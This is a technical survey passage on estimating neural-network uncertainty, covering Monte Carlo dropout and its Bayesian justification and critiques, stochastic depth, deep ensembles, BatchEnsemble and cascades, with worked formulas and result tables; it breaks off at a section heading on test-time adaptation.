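Most people set the dropout rate by hand, often to 0.5, or search over a grid of values, according to *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021). *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports a grid search in which accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and the final model used 12.5%. Choosing the rate by accuracy is sensible for the prediction, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the spread finds errors. It makes sense to also compute the failure-detection AUROC at each rate, using the same held-out labels. Small networks tolerate less dropout, and Gal and Ghahramani used rates of 0.05 and 0.005 in networks with 50 hidden units.

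In convolutional networks, dropout usually goes just before the last fully connected layer. The earlier layers then give the same output on every pass, so a program can save computation by storing that output and reusing it. The chip designer Arm (2021) recommends this placement for object detectors and reports that it roughly doubles inference time. For example, if 5% of the computation comes after the first dropout layer, twenty passes take 0.95 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as much computation as one. However, all passes share the same features, a limitation that matters most on shifted data.

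No single dropout placement seems to be best for every network. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, tried several placements in three object detectors. Dropout in earlier layers gave better calibration and ranking in Faster R-CNN, while later layers were better for both in RT-DETR. In YOLOv8, early layers gave the best calibration and late layers the best ranking.

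The number of passes matters less. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw smooth plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate, and Müller and colleagues saw only a minor effect between 5 and 20. If a class's probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 across masks, its average has a standard error of 0.06 with 10 passes and 0.03 with 50. Mutual information and variance are also too low on average with few passes, so a threshold set with 10 passes won't be right for 50. Passes can run in parallel until the hardware is full. On the GPU in *Risk-Aware Planning by Confidence Estimation using Deep Learning-Based Perception* (2019), that happened at about five passes, after which runtime rose significantly.

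Many pretrained networks were trained without dropout. Adding it only at prediction time can badly reduce accuracy, because the later layers have not learned to handle missing inputs. It is safer to add the dropout layers and then continue training. Müller and colleagues trained all of Faster R-CNN for another 12 epochs. They trained the other two detectors for 20 more epochs, updating only the modified layers. With minimal fine-tuning, the detectors tolerated dropout rates of only about 0.01.

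### Gal and Ghahramani's argument

The procedure is simple enough to justify by its results alone, but Gal and Ghahramani justified it more strongly, on the grounds that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference.

An ordinary trained network has one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights $\omega$. It starts from a prior $p(\omega)$, here one that favours small weights. The training inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ turn this into a posterior $p(\omega \mid X, Y)$, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages over all possible weights:

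$$p(y \mid x, X, Y) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid X, Y)\, d\omega$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and makes the two as similar as possible. Gal and Ghahramani choose a $q$ that takes a matrix $M_i$ of learned weights for each layer $i$ and sets random columns to zero:

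$$W_i = M_i \,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-p_i)$$

Each $z_{i,j}$ is 1 with probability $1-p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and a zero removes unit $j$ from the layer's input. Drawing weights from $q$ is therefore the same as running the network with a dropout mask.

Similarity here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence from $q$ to the posterior is as hard to compute as the posterior itself, but the same $q$ also minimises an easier quantity:

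$$-\int q(\omega) \log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr)$$

The integral is a data term. It is low when networks drawn from $q$ give the training labels high probability. The KL divergence is a prior term, which grows as $q$ moves away from the prior. Gal and Ghahramani estimate the data term using one random mask per training example, which is how dropout training already computes its loss. They approximate the prior term by a penalty on squared weights. For a classifier with $N$ training examples, and leaving out the bias terms, this gives

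$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega_n) + \sum_i \frac{(1-p_i)\,\ell^2}{2N}\,\lVert M_i \rVert^2$$

where $\ell$, the prior length-scale, sets how strongly the prior pulls the weights towards zero. This is the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay. On this reading, anyone who has trained a network this way has already fitted $q$, and the $T$ passes estimate the predictive integral with $q$ in place of the posterior. In regression, the predictive variance is the variance of the passes plus that of the observation noise, which the user has to estimate separately.

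The prior term has to be approximated because $q$ consists of isolated points while the prior is continuous, which makes the KL divergence between them infinite. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by replacing each point with a narrow Gaussian. Müller and colleagues, who use a similar derivation for a different kind of dropout, acknowledge that the exact calculation is ill-posed and use weight decay instead.

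The argument also links dropout to Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a covariance function specifies how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. Gal and Ghahramani use

$$K(x, x') = \int p(w)\,p(b)\,\sigma(w^\top x + b)\,\sigma(w^\top x' + b)\,dw\,db$$

where $\sigma$ is the network's activation function, $w$ a random weight vector and $b$ a random bias. The product inside the integral is one hidden unit's output on $x$ times its output on $x'$. Averaging this product over many random units approximates the integral, so a wide hidden layer approximates a Gaussian process. Several layers approximate a deep Gaussian process, in which the output of one process is the input of the next.

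The activation function affects how uncertainty behaves away from the data. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested how they extrapolated. Without sampling, a ReLU network confidently predicted a value that made no sense. With sampling, its average prediction was no better, but the spread of its predictions grew with distance from the data. In a network with tanh units, whose outputs can't exceed 1, the spread stayed bounded.

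### One linear unit

A single linear unit shows where the spread in dropout predictions comes from. Suppose it has weights (1, 1) and inputs (1, 1), so its output without dropout is 2. With a dropout rate of 0.5 and the usual rescaling, each input is either dropped or doubled. The four equally likely masks give outputs of 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the mean is 2 and the variance is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2.

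In general, the output and its variance over masks are

$$f = \sum_k \frac{z_k w_k x_k}{1-p}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(f) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k (w_k x_k)^2$$

The variance depends on the dropout rate and the size of each contribution $w_k x_k$. Neither the number of training examples nor the input's distance from them appears in the formula. With the weights above, the input (10, 10) has a variance of 200 and the input (0, 0) has a variance of zero, even if the training set has many inputs like the first and none like the second.

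The training data can still affect the variance through the weights, so one has to look at what training does to them. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked this out for a linear unit with $K$ equal weights, constant inputs and no rescaling, correcting an earlier calculation by Ian Osband. If the targets have average $\bar y$ and training minimises squared error, the variance at convergence is

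$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \frac{K p(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{(K - Kp + p)^2}$$

The formula still does not include the number of training examples or the noise in the targets. Verdoja and Kyrki checked it with 500 weights and targets averaging 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula predicts a variance of 0.050. They measured 0.058 with mild noise in the targets and 0.076 with much stronger noise. Raising the rate to 0.5 had a far larger effect than increasing the noise. The predicted variance rose to 0.199, and the measured values were 0.214 and 0.249 at the same two noise levels.

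Verdoja and Kyrki found similar behaviour in a small non-linear network. Trained on noisy data whose average was 0.5 everywhere, it learned weights of zero and a last-layer bias of 0.5. Dropout doesn't affect biases, so the spread of the predictions disappeared even though the data were noisy. Without that bias, the spread was constant and depended on the dropout rate. In other tests, it grew with the size of the output. They suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, since non-linear layers after it can reduce the influence of output size on the spread. This conflicts with placing dropout near the end of the network to save computation.

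In larger networks, the weights can sometimes compensate for the dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani trained tanh networks on the carbon dioxide data at rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The spread of predictions differed early in training but was almost indistinguishable once the networks had converged, so stopping early could leave a spread that mostly reflects the chosen rate. In their regression benchmarks, training ten times longer also considerably improved accuracy and log-likelihood.

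### Is it Bayesian?

A Bayesian posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the dropout distribution may not narrow. If the loss, regulariser and dropout rate are fixed, copying every training example a thousand times leaves the distribution unchanged, because the average loss is the same. They call this lemma somewhat contrived, but it applies to any architecture.

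The weight decay in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation is divided by $N$, so it weakens as $N$ grows. This gives no reason for the spread to shrink, because weaker weight decay allows larger weights.

The better reply is that the rate itself should change. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, which acknowledges discussions with Osband, describe a fixed rate as a degeneracy. With the rate fixed, a network can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. They therefore learn the rate of each layer during training. The part of the prior term that depends only on the rates, which one can ignore when they are fixed, then becomes important:

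$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i K_i\,H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Here $K_i$ is the number of units that dropout can remove in layer $i$. This term pushes every rate towards 0.5, and its influence fades as $N$ grows, which lets the data term push the rates down. Gradient descent can't adjust the probability of an on-off switch directly, so Gal and colleagues replace the switch with a smooth version:

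$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

The program draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the unit's output by $1-\tilde z$. With a small temperature $t$, such as 0.1, $\tilde z$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1.

On synthetic data from a noisy straight line, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 with 10 training points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty also fell, which Osband and colleagues say a fixed rate fails to achieve. On MNIST, only the first layers' rates fell to zero. In a road-scene network, different starting values led to similar rates. *Advanced Dropout* (2020) reports the same for another way of learning the rates, which settled near 0.06 on MNIST and 0.15 on CIFAR-10.

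The gains were small. When four methods were ranked by test log-likelihood on nine regression datasets, learned dropout rates had an average rank of 2.44 and hand-tuned rates 2.56, a difference well within the error bars. On the road scenes, learned rates raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 67.2% to 67.4% and also improved calibration. The main benefit may be avoiding a grid search. Osband and colleagues add that learning the rate gives no guarantee about how close the result is to exact Bayesian inference.

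Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of the distribution. A model with ten weights has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ dropout masks, so $q$ contains at most 1,024 functions. They fitted such a model to data from a known function of the same form, and none of the 1,024 was the true one. The dropout posterior therefore gave the true function zero probability, whereas Gaussian approximations gave it a positive density. The locations of the 1,024 functions are also an artefact of dropout, because training finds one set of weights and all the others come from setting some of those weights to zero, regardless of which alternatives the data make plausible.

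The zero probability is not very worrying in practice, because five separately trained networks also give zero probability to all but five functions and can still disagree usefully. The complaint about the artefact is more serious, because it casts doubt on whether the spread will be wide where the data allow several answers. Osband and other colleagues had reported something similar in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), where dropout samples stayed close to a single fit even though networks trained on resampled data varied more. Learned rates do not fix this, because a layer's rate is the same for every input. Lowering it narrows the spread everywhere, and only the weights can make the spread wider for some inputs than for others.

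### A gap in the data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether the weights do this. They generated data from a one-dimensional function, a sine wave plus a random quadratic, and removed all training points between −0.5 and 0.5. A useful uncertainty estimate should be higher in this gap than where there are data. They used 15, 50 or 150 training points with noise of standard deviation 0.05, and repeated the test with 50 points and noise of standard deviation 0.2.

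The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. It was compared with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights were sampled with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow but more accurate method. More data improved the fit of all three models. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network had 95% intervals that were narrow near the training points and wide in the gap between them and beyond the edges of the data. The dropout interval had nearly the same width everywhere, including in the gap, even when stronger noise made it wider overall.

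The dropout network's predictions depended heavily on the random seed. Across four seeds, the mean squared error ranged from 0.14 to 0.33, though the interval kept the same flat shape. The networks differed mostly where there were no data, so pooling their predictions produced an interval that widened in the gap and at the edges, much like those of the Bayesian models. The pooled interval resembled those even more closely when the networks had been trained without dropout. This suggests that the useful variation came from the separate training runs, so getting it requires training several networks, as a deep ensemble does.

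A two-dimensional test gave the same result. The training points surrounded a circular hole in which the surface was rippled. Djupskås and colleagues gave the dropout network 10,000 points and the Gaussian process 500, so that both fitted the training region about equally well. Inside the hole, the variance of the Gaussian process rose, while the dropout network made large errors with no increase in variance, which is the regression counterpart of a confident error.

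These are toy problems with one or two inputs and small networks, and the results may not carry over to image classifiers. The comparison is also imperfect because the dropout network used ReLU units and the Bayesian network used tanh. The experiments kept the dropout rate fixed, so they don't test learned rates. Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method entirely.

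The linear unit suggests why the spread did grow in the carbon dioxide experiment. Far outside the data, the outputs of ReLU units keep growing, and the variance grows with them. In a gap between training points, the outputs are of ordinary size, so the variance need not rise. If this is right, dropout will detect inputs that are extreme in scale more readily than inputs that are merely unfamiliar, and most shifted photographs and scans are merely unfamiliar.

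### Dropping regions and whole blocks

Several variants change what the random mask removes. In a convolutional layer, neighbouring positions carry much the same information, so removing single values has little effect. DropBlock removes connected regions instead. Stochastic depth works on residual networks, in which each block adds a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$. It skips the correction at random, so the block outputs

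$$x + b\,F(x)$$

where $b$ is 0 or 1. Each pass then runs a network of a different effective depth.

Müller and colleagues compared all three methods in object detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They measure accuracy by mean average precision and ranking by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is AURC with accuracy in place of risk. Higher is better for both, and lower is better for ECE. Before scoring, the system discards detections below the confidence threshold given in the table.

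| Detector | Method | Confidence threshold | Average precision | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Dropout | 0.40 | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN | DropBlock | 0.40 | 0.258 | 0.200 | 0.653 |
| Faster R-CNN | Stochastic depth | 0.50 | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8 | Dropout | 0.15 | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8 | DropBlock | 0.15 | 0.473 | 0.063 | 0.771 |
| YOLOv8 | Stochastic depth | 0.20 | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
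| RT-DETR | Dropout | 0.50 | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
| RT-DETR | DropBlock | 0.50 | 0.420 | 0.077 | 0.813 |
| RT-DETR | Stochastic depth | 0.50 | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |

Dropout was the most accurate method in every detector, but stochastic depth always ranked detections better than dropout did. Part of that advantage may come from the settings, because the confidence threshold was higher for stochastic depth than for dropout in two detectors. Müller and colleagues report the best configuration of each method and say that this threshold has the largest influence on the balance between accuracy and ranking. The fairest comparison is on RT-DETR, where both methods used the same threshold, drop rate, layers and number of passes. Stochastic depth's ranking score there was 0.058 better than dropout's, and its average precision was 0.021 lower. DropBlock ranked detections best on RT-DETR but was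 the least accurate, and in YOLOv8 and RT-DETR it was usable only in the last backbone layer. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary detector with a single pass, so it can't show whether any of the three methods is worth the extra passes.

Müller and colleagues also tested the detectors on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of objects in bad weather, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. Average precision dropped sharply as the images became less like the training photographs, while predictive entropy rose only slightly. Stochastic depth and ordinary dropout behaved almost identically in this test.

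## Building a deep ensemble

Djupskås and colleagues got a useful interval from dropout networks only by pooling several training runs. A deep ensemble relies on this variation between runs. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Their recipe is short:

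1. Choose a loss that is a proper scoring rule. The usual cross-entropy loss of a classifier is the negative log-likelihood, so it already qualifies.
2. Give each of $M$ networks its own random starting weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Train every network separately on the whole training set, shuffling the data differently for each. The runs can go in parallel.
4. Optionally, add adversarial training, described below.
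5. Average the $M$ outputs with equal weight, and compute predictive entropy, mutual information or variance from them.

Each member of a deep ensemble trains on the whole dataset, whereas bagging, an older ensemble method, gives each member a random resample of the data. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually do better with more data. Bagging made the results worse in these experiments, and random initial weights and data shuffling provided enough variety without it.

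Adversarial training adds a slightly altered copy of each training input, changed in the direction that increases the loss $\ell$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\epsilon$ is 1% of the input's range. The network learns to give the same answer for $x$ and $x'$, which smooths its predictions around the training data. This improved results on MNIST at every ensemble size. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit faded as the ensemble grew.

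### Combining means and variances

A regression network normally outputs one number and trains on squared error, which gives no measure of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add a second output, so that the network predicts both a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. They train both with the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, which is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

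A large variance reduces the penalty for a wrong mean but increases the first term. For a given error, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error.

The ensemble's prediction is then a mixture of $M$ Gaussians, which they replace with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance:

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2$$

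Suppose three networks predict means of 10, 12 and 14, each with a variance of 1. The combined mean is 12. The average of $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$ is (101 + 145 + 197)/3 = 147.67, and subtracting 144 leaves a variance of 3.67. The average predicted noise contributes 1 of this, and the disagreement between the means contributes 2.67. If all three had predicted 12, the combined variance would be 1, even if the true value were 20.

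A common shortcut is to train the networks on squared error and use only the spread of their means as the uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with five networks on 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, and the uncertainty estimates were worse than with learned variances. But learning the variance can reduce accuracy. On the Energy benchmark, the ensemble had a better negative log-likelihood than dropout did in Gal and Ghahramani's results (1.38 against 1.99), but a larger typical error (2.09 against 1.66).

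### Why different starts give different functions

A network's loss depends on all its weights and can be pictured as a landscape that training descends. For deep networks, this landscape has many separate low regions, or basins. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated whether networks in different basins also make different predictions. They might not, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its outputs.

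In "Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" (2019), Fort et al. trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and repeated some tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Networks from different random starts were similarly accurate, but their weight vectors were almost orthogonal and they classified many images differently. Snapshots from a single training run gave much more similar predictions. The order of the training data also made the networks differ, but the starting weights had a larger effect.

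The study then sampled variants of one trained network using dropout masks, two kinds of Gaussian noise fitted to the last steps of training, and random directions in weight space. Some variants had quite different weights, yet their predictions stayed close to those of the original network. For dropout, this is to be expected, since every mask removes parts of the same learned solution. Variants that disagreed more with the original were less accurate, and independently trained networks offered a better trade-off between accuracy and diversity. The advantage of independent training was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks. However, the test varied the dropout rate at random, whereas Monte Carlo dropout normally keeps the rate used in training.

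Independent networks also disagreed more on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues showed SVHN digits to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence among five samples from each method. It was 0.384 for independent networks, 0.155 for random directions around one solution, and 0.034 for the simpler Gaussian noise. They did not report a figure for dropout in this test. On corrupted images, combining several independent networks with sampling around each one worked better than either method alone, so the two sources of variation are partly complementary.

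Some researchers describe an ensemble as an approximation to the Bayesian posterior, with one sample per basin. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to El Niño forecasts, points out that the ensemble doesn't converge to the true posterior even with infinitely many members, because every member sits at the bottom of a basin. According to the same paper, ensemble methods that are guaranteed to converge don't beat the plain recipe. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes one way to get closer to the posterior, by pulling each member's weights towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero.

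### Correlated errors

Networks that learn different functions can still make the same mistakes. If two ten-class networks were each 90% accurate and their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18.9% of inputs and give the same wrong answer on only 0.1%. Fort and colleagues derived this limit on disagreement for the general case and found that real networks disagree less, even when trained from different initializations.

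Ensemble members share their training data and architecture, so they can all learn the same shortcut, and different starting weights do not discourage this. Mislabeled examples can mislead every member. Some inputs also resemble the wrong class. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested a digit-trained ensemble on Not-MNIST letters, its members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

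A little algebra shows how much correlation matters. Suppose each member's error has mean zero and variance 1, and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}$$

With uncorrelated errors, five members reduce the variance to 0.2. At a correlation of 0.8, five members reduce it only to 0.84, and infinitely many would still leave 0.8. The expected spread of the five members around their own average equals the variance removed by averaging, which is 0.16 at this correlation. Using that spread to estimate the ensemble's error variance would give a value about five times too low. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, likewise warns that members with highly correlated solutions produce narrow uncertainty even when their shared prediction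 is inaccurate.

The formula also helps in choosing how many members to train. Whatever the correlation, two members achieve half of the possible reduction, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%. The ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fit this pattern well. Negative log-likelihood was lower than a single network's by 0.092 with two members, 0.150 with five and 0.170 with ten. Classification error fell from 22.2% to 19.1% with five members and to 18.7% with ten. Doubling an ensemble of five therefore improves results only slightly, and it can't remove the errors the members share.

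*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) tested several ways to try to reduce the correlation by training members to disagree. Across nearly 600 ensembles, these methods often hurt high-capacity networks, while discouraging disagreement was often harmless. Mixing architectures avoids making the members worse, but the paper found that choosing stronger members still helped more than choosing more varied ones. These findings concern predictive performance, so a more varied ensemble might still be better at flagging errors.

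### Does disagreement add anything?

Fort and colleagues argue that diversity explains why ensembles do better than other methods on shifted data. Abe and colleagues tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into the variance $V$ of its members' predictions and the members' average uncertainty. They found that $V$ was nearly the same on shifted images as on ordinary ones with the same average member uncertainty, so diversity gave little separate warning of shift. Total variance rose under shift only because more images fell into the range where each member was uncertain by itself.

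A Gaussian process can avoid this failure. Abe and colleagues fitted one to 25 noisy points between 0 and 5 and examined its predictions between −5 and 0, where it had no data. Its posterior variance was much higher there than near the data, even where the noise level was the same. They conclude that ensemble members shouldn't be treated as true samples from a posterior, and they advise caution in using disagreement between members to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

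The experiment compares shifted images with unshifted ones, not wrong predictions with right ones. Disagreement could therefore still help to rank errors among images from the same source. An identity from the paper shows where it can't. If $B(p, y)$ is the Brier score of a prediction $p$ when the true class is $y$, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m B(p_m, y) - B(\bar p, y) = V$$

The ensemble's Brier score on an input is lower than its members' mean score by exactly the variance $V$, whichever class is correct. For example, if the first class is correct, two members that output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) have Brier scores of 0.0002 and 1.9602, with a mean of 0.98. Their averaged prediction scores 0.50, so the gain is 0.48. If both members make the same confident error, $V$ is zero and the ensemble scores as badly as one network.

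### One larger network instead

Abe and colleagues also claim that a single larger network can do whatever an ensemble does. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had almost the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on the newly collected CIFAR-10.1. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 on much the same images. Their gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two equally good ensembles. If $V$ measures the gain from averaging, and a larger network achieves similar gains, then disagreement mostly shows which images a larger network would handle better.

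Their other test used 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Across single networks, accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on shifted data fairly well, so a method offers extra robustness only if it beats this trend. Ensembles followed the trend for accuracy, negative log-likelihood, Brier score and a version of calibration error. Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of mixed architectures and BatchEnsemble, a method described below that needs less computation, also followed it. Ensembles did better than their members on shifted data, but by about as much as their gains on ordinary data would predict.

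Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, explain these results theoretically using random-feature models, in which the hidden layer is random and only the last layer is trained. When each model has more features than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance among members is then the expected squared difference between a finite model and the infinitely wide one, so it measures the effect of capacity rather than a lack of data. The result is exact without regularisation and approximate with a small amount of regularisation.

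The theory leaves out the exploration of separate basins, which Fort and colleagues consider essential. Once the random features are fixed, training the last layer has only one solution. Dern and colleagues acknowledge that random-feature models can't fully explain neural networks. In their experiments, real networks showed a similar but weaker pattern.

Other experiments are less favourable to the single network. In a 2019 control experiment, covered below with the comparisons on shifted data, wider networks did not match ensembles. In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis (2023) compared ensembles of two with larger single networks, using five sizes each of EfficientNet and MobileNet-V2 trained on ImageNet. Ensembling reliably improved detection of unknown classes. Scaling up did not always help, and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant photographs,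 larger EfficientNets were sometimes worse than smaller ones.

This counts against replacing an ensemble with a larger network, but it doesn't show that disagreement between members is useful. For this test, Xia and Bouganis averaged the members' individual uncertainty scores and didn't use disagreement directly. Ensembles may help mainly because an average of two scores is less noisy than a single score.

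Computing requirements don't decide between an ensemble and a wider network either. If the wider network has four times the units in every layer, most of its weight matrices are sixteen times as large, while an ensemble of four has only four times the weights. Xia and Bouganis found that, for accepting or rejecting predictions, larger single networks were slightly better at low computing budgets and ensembles could be better at high ones. Abe and colleagues say that matching an ensemble with one network is not always straightforward, and they still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model.

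### BatchEnsemble

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, storage and prediction compute of one network. Comparing it first with a single network after temperature scaling helps show whether the ensemble is worth the extra resources. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* cites work by Ashukha and colleagues (2020) showing that common measures on unshifted data overstate the benefit of ensembles unless calibration is controlled for.

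BatchEnsemble tries to avoid most of the cost by sharing weights. Each layer has one full weight matrix $W$, and member $i$ rescales its rows and columns with two short vectors of its own:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Five copies would need 1.3 million, while five BatchEnsemble members need 5,120 more than a single copy. All members can also run in one pass.

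In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026), Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues tested whether BatchEnsemble's members really differ. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, five times per method, then tested them on the strongest corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and on distinguishing SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Mutual information, corrupted | AUROC, SVHN |
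|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 0.323 | – | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 | 0.888 |

BatchEnsemble did about as well as a single network. In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, its members' weight vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the members made almost identical predictions on ordinary, shifted and unfamiliar images.

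Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for tabular data and time series in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*. With ten members, BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles in accuracy and uncertainty and usually beat Monte Carlo dropout. On census data, it needed about a sixth as many weights as a deep ensemble. To create a shift, they removed the highest and lowest values of two important features from the training data. On California house prices, the variance among members rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. The deep ensemble's greater disagreement was not clearly better, because both methods had a mean squared error of only about 0.03.

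Blørstad and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks make it hard for BatchEnsemble members to diverge because they reuse the same weights across an image, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain the MNIST result. Network size may be another reason. Their networks had hidden layers of 32 units, and in a layer with 32 inputs and outputs, the scaling vectors of ten members contain 640 numbers, compared with 1,024 shared weights. In a wide layer, the vectors' share is tiny. The original BatchEnsemble paper also reported good results on images, with larger networks and much longer training, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the discrepancy largely to this difference in scale. They recommend reporting the disagreement among members alongside accuracy and calibration, which would show whether an efficient ensemble has collapsed into one model.

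### Running the second network only when needed

A cascade keeps the full ensemble but doesn't run every member on every input. In the version by Xia and Bouganis, the second network runs only if the first network's uncertainty falls within a window around the threshold for accepting or rejecting a prediction, because a second prediction is most likely to change the decision there.

With the window set to include 20% of ordinary validation images, an ensemble of two needs about 1.2 times as much computation as one network. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the error rate held at 5%, a single network could accept 54.2% of images, the full ensemble 57.5% and the cascade 57.0%. Their average times per image on a processor were 40, 84 and 51 milliseconds, respectively. The cascade doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, and the window suits only the threshold chosen for it. Under shift,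 more inputs can fall inside the window and slow the system down. Operators can correct this by resetting the window on unlabelled data from the new setting.

A cascade handles confident errors poorly. If the first network is wrong with high confidence, its uncertainty is far below the threshold, so the system accepts the answer without running the second network and misses any disagreement the full ensemble would have revealed. Such cases are rare, so the error rate at the chosen threshold may still be almost as good as the full ensemble's, but a cascade is a poor choice where a single confident error would do serious harm.

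### Several copies of one pretrained model

Training a large model five times from random weights is often too expensive, so engineers may instead fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model. The copies can differ in the order of their training data and in any newly added output layer, but they start with nearly the same weights. The ensemble therefore loses the variation in starting weights that Fort and colleagues found to be the main source of diversity.

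*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes a related observation by Frankle and colleagues (2020) that, after an early point in training, copies of a network that continue with different data orders and augmentations remain linearly connected. This means that the loss does not rise much along a straight line between their weights. Fine-tuning starts long after that point, so copies fine-tuned from the same network will probably end up in the same basin. Fort and colleagues also found that networks sampled from successive cycles of a single long run were less diverse than independent networks, which they attribute to the shared start.

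This evidence is indirect because neither experiment fine-tuned copies of a large pretrained model. Networks in one basin can still disagree on some inputs. An engineer can check an ensemble without labels by measuring how often its members give different answers on shifted data. If they almost never disagree, the extra copies add computation but little information about errors.

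## Adapting a model at test time, and what this does to its confidence

Engineers use test-time adaptation to regain accuracy under distribution shift, but updating the model also changes the softmax confidence that people would use to find its errors.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *TENT*, studied adaptation using only the model's parameters and the test inputs. This restriction is realistic because a company may distribute a model without its training data for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit. They judged methods by error rate. Their closing discussion mentions that calibration might improve adaptation, but this section is about the reverse effect.

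### Recalculating batch statistics

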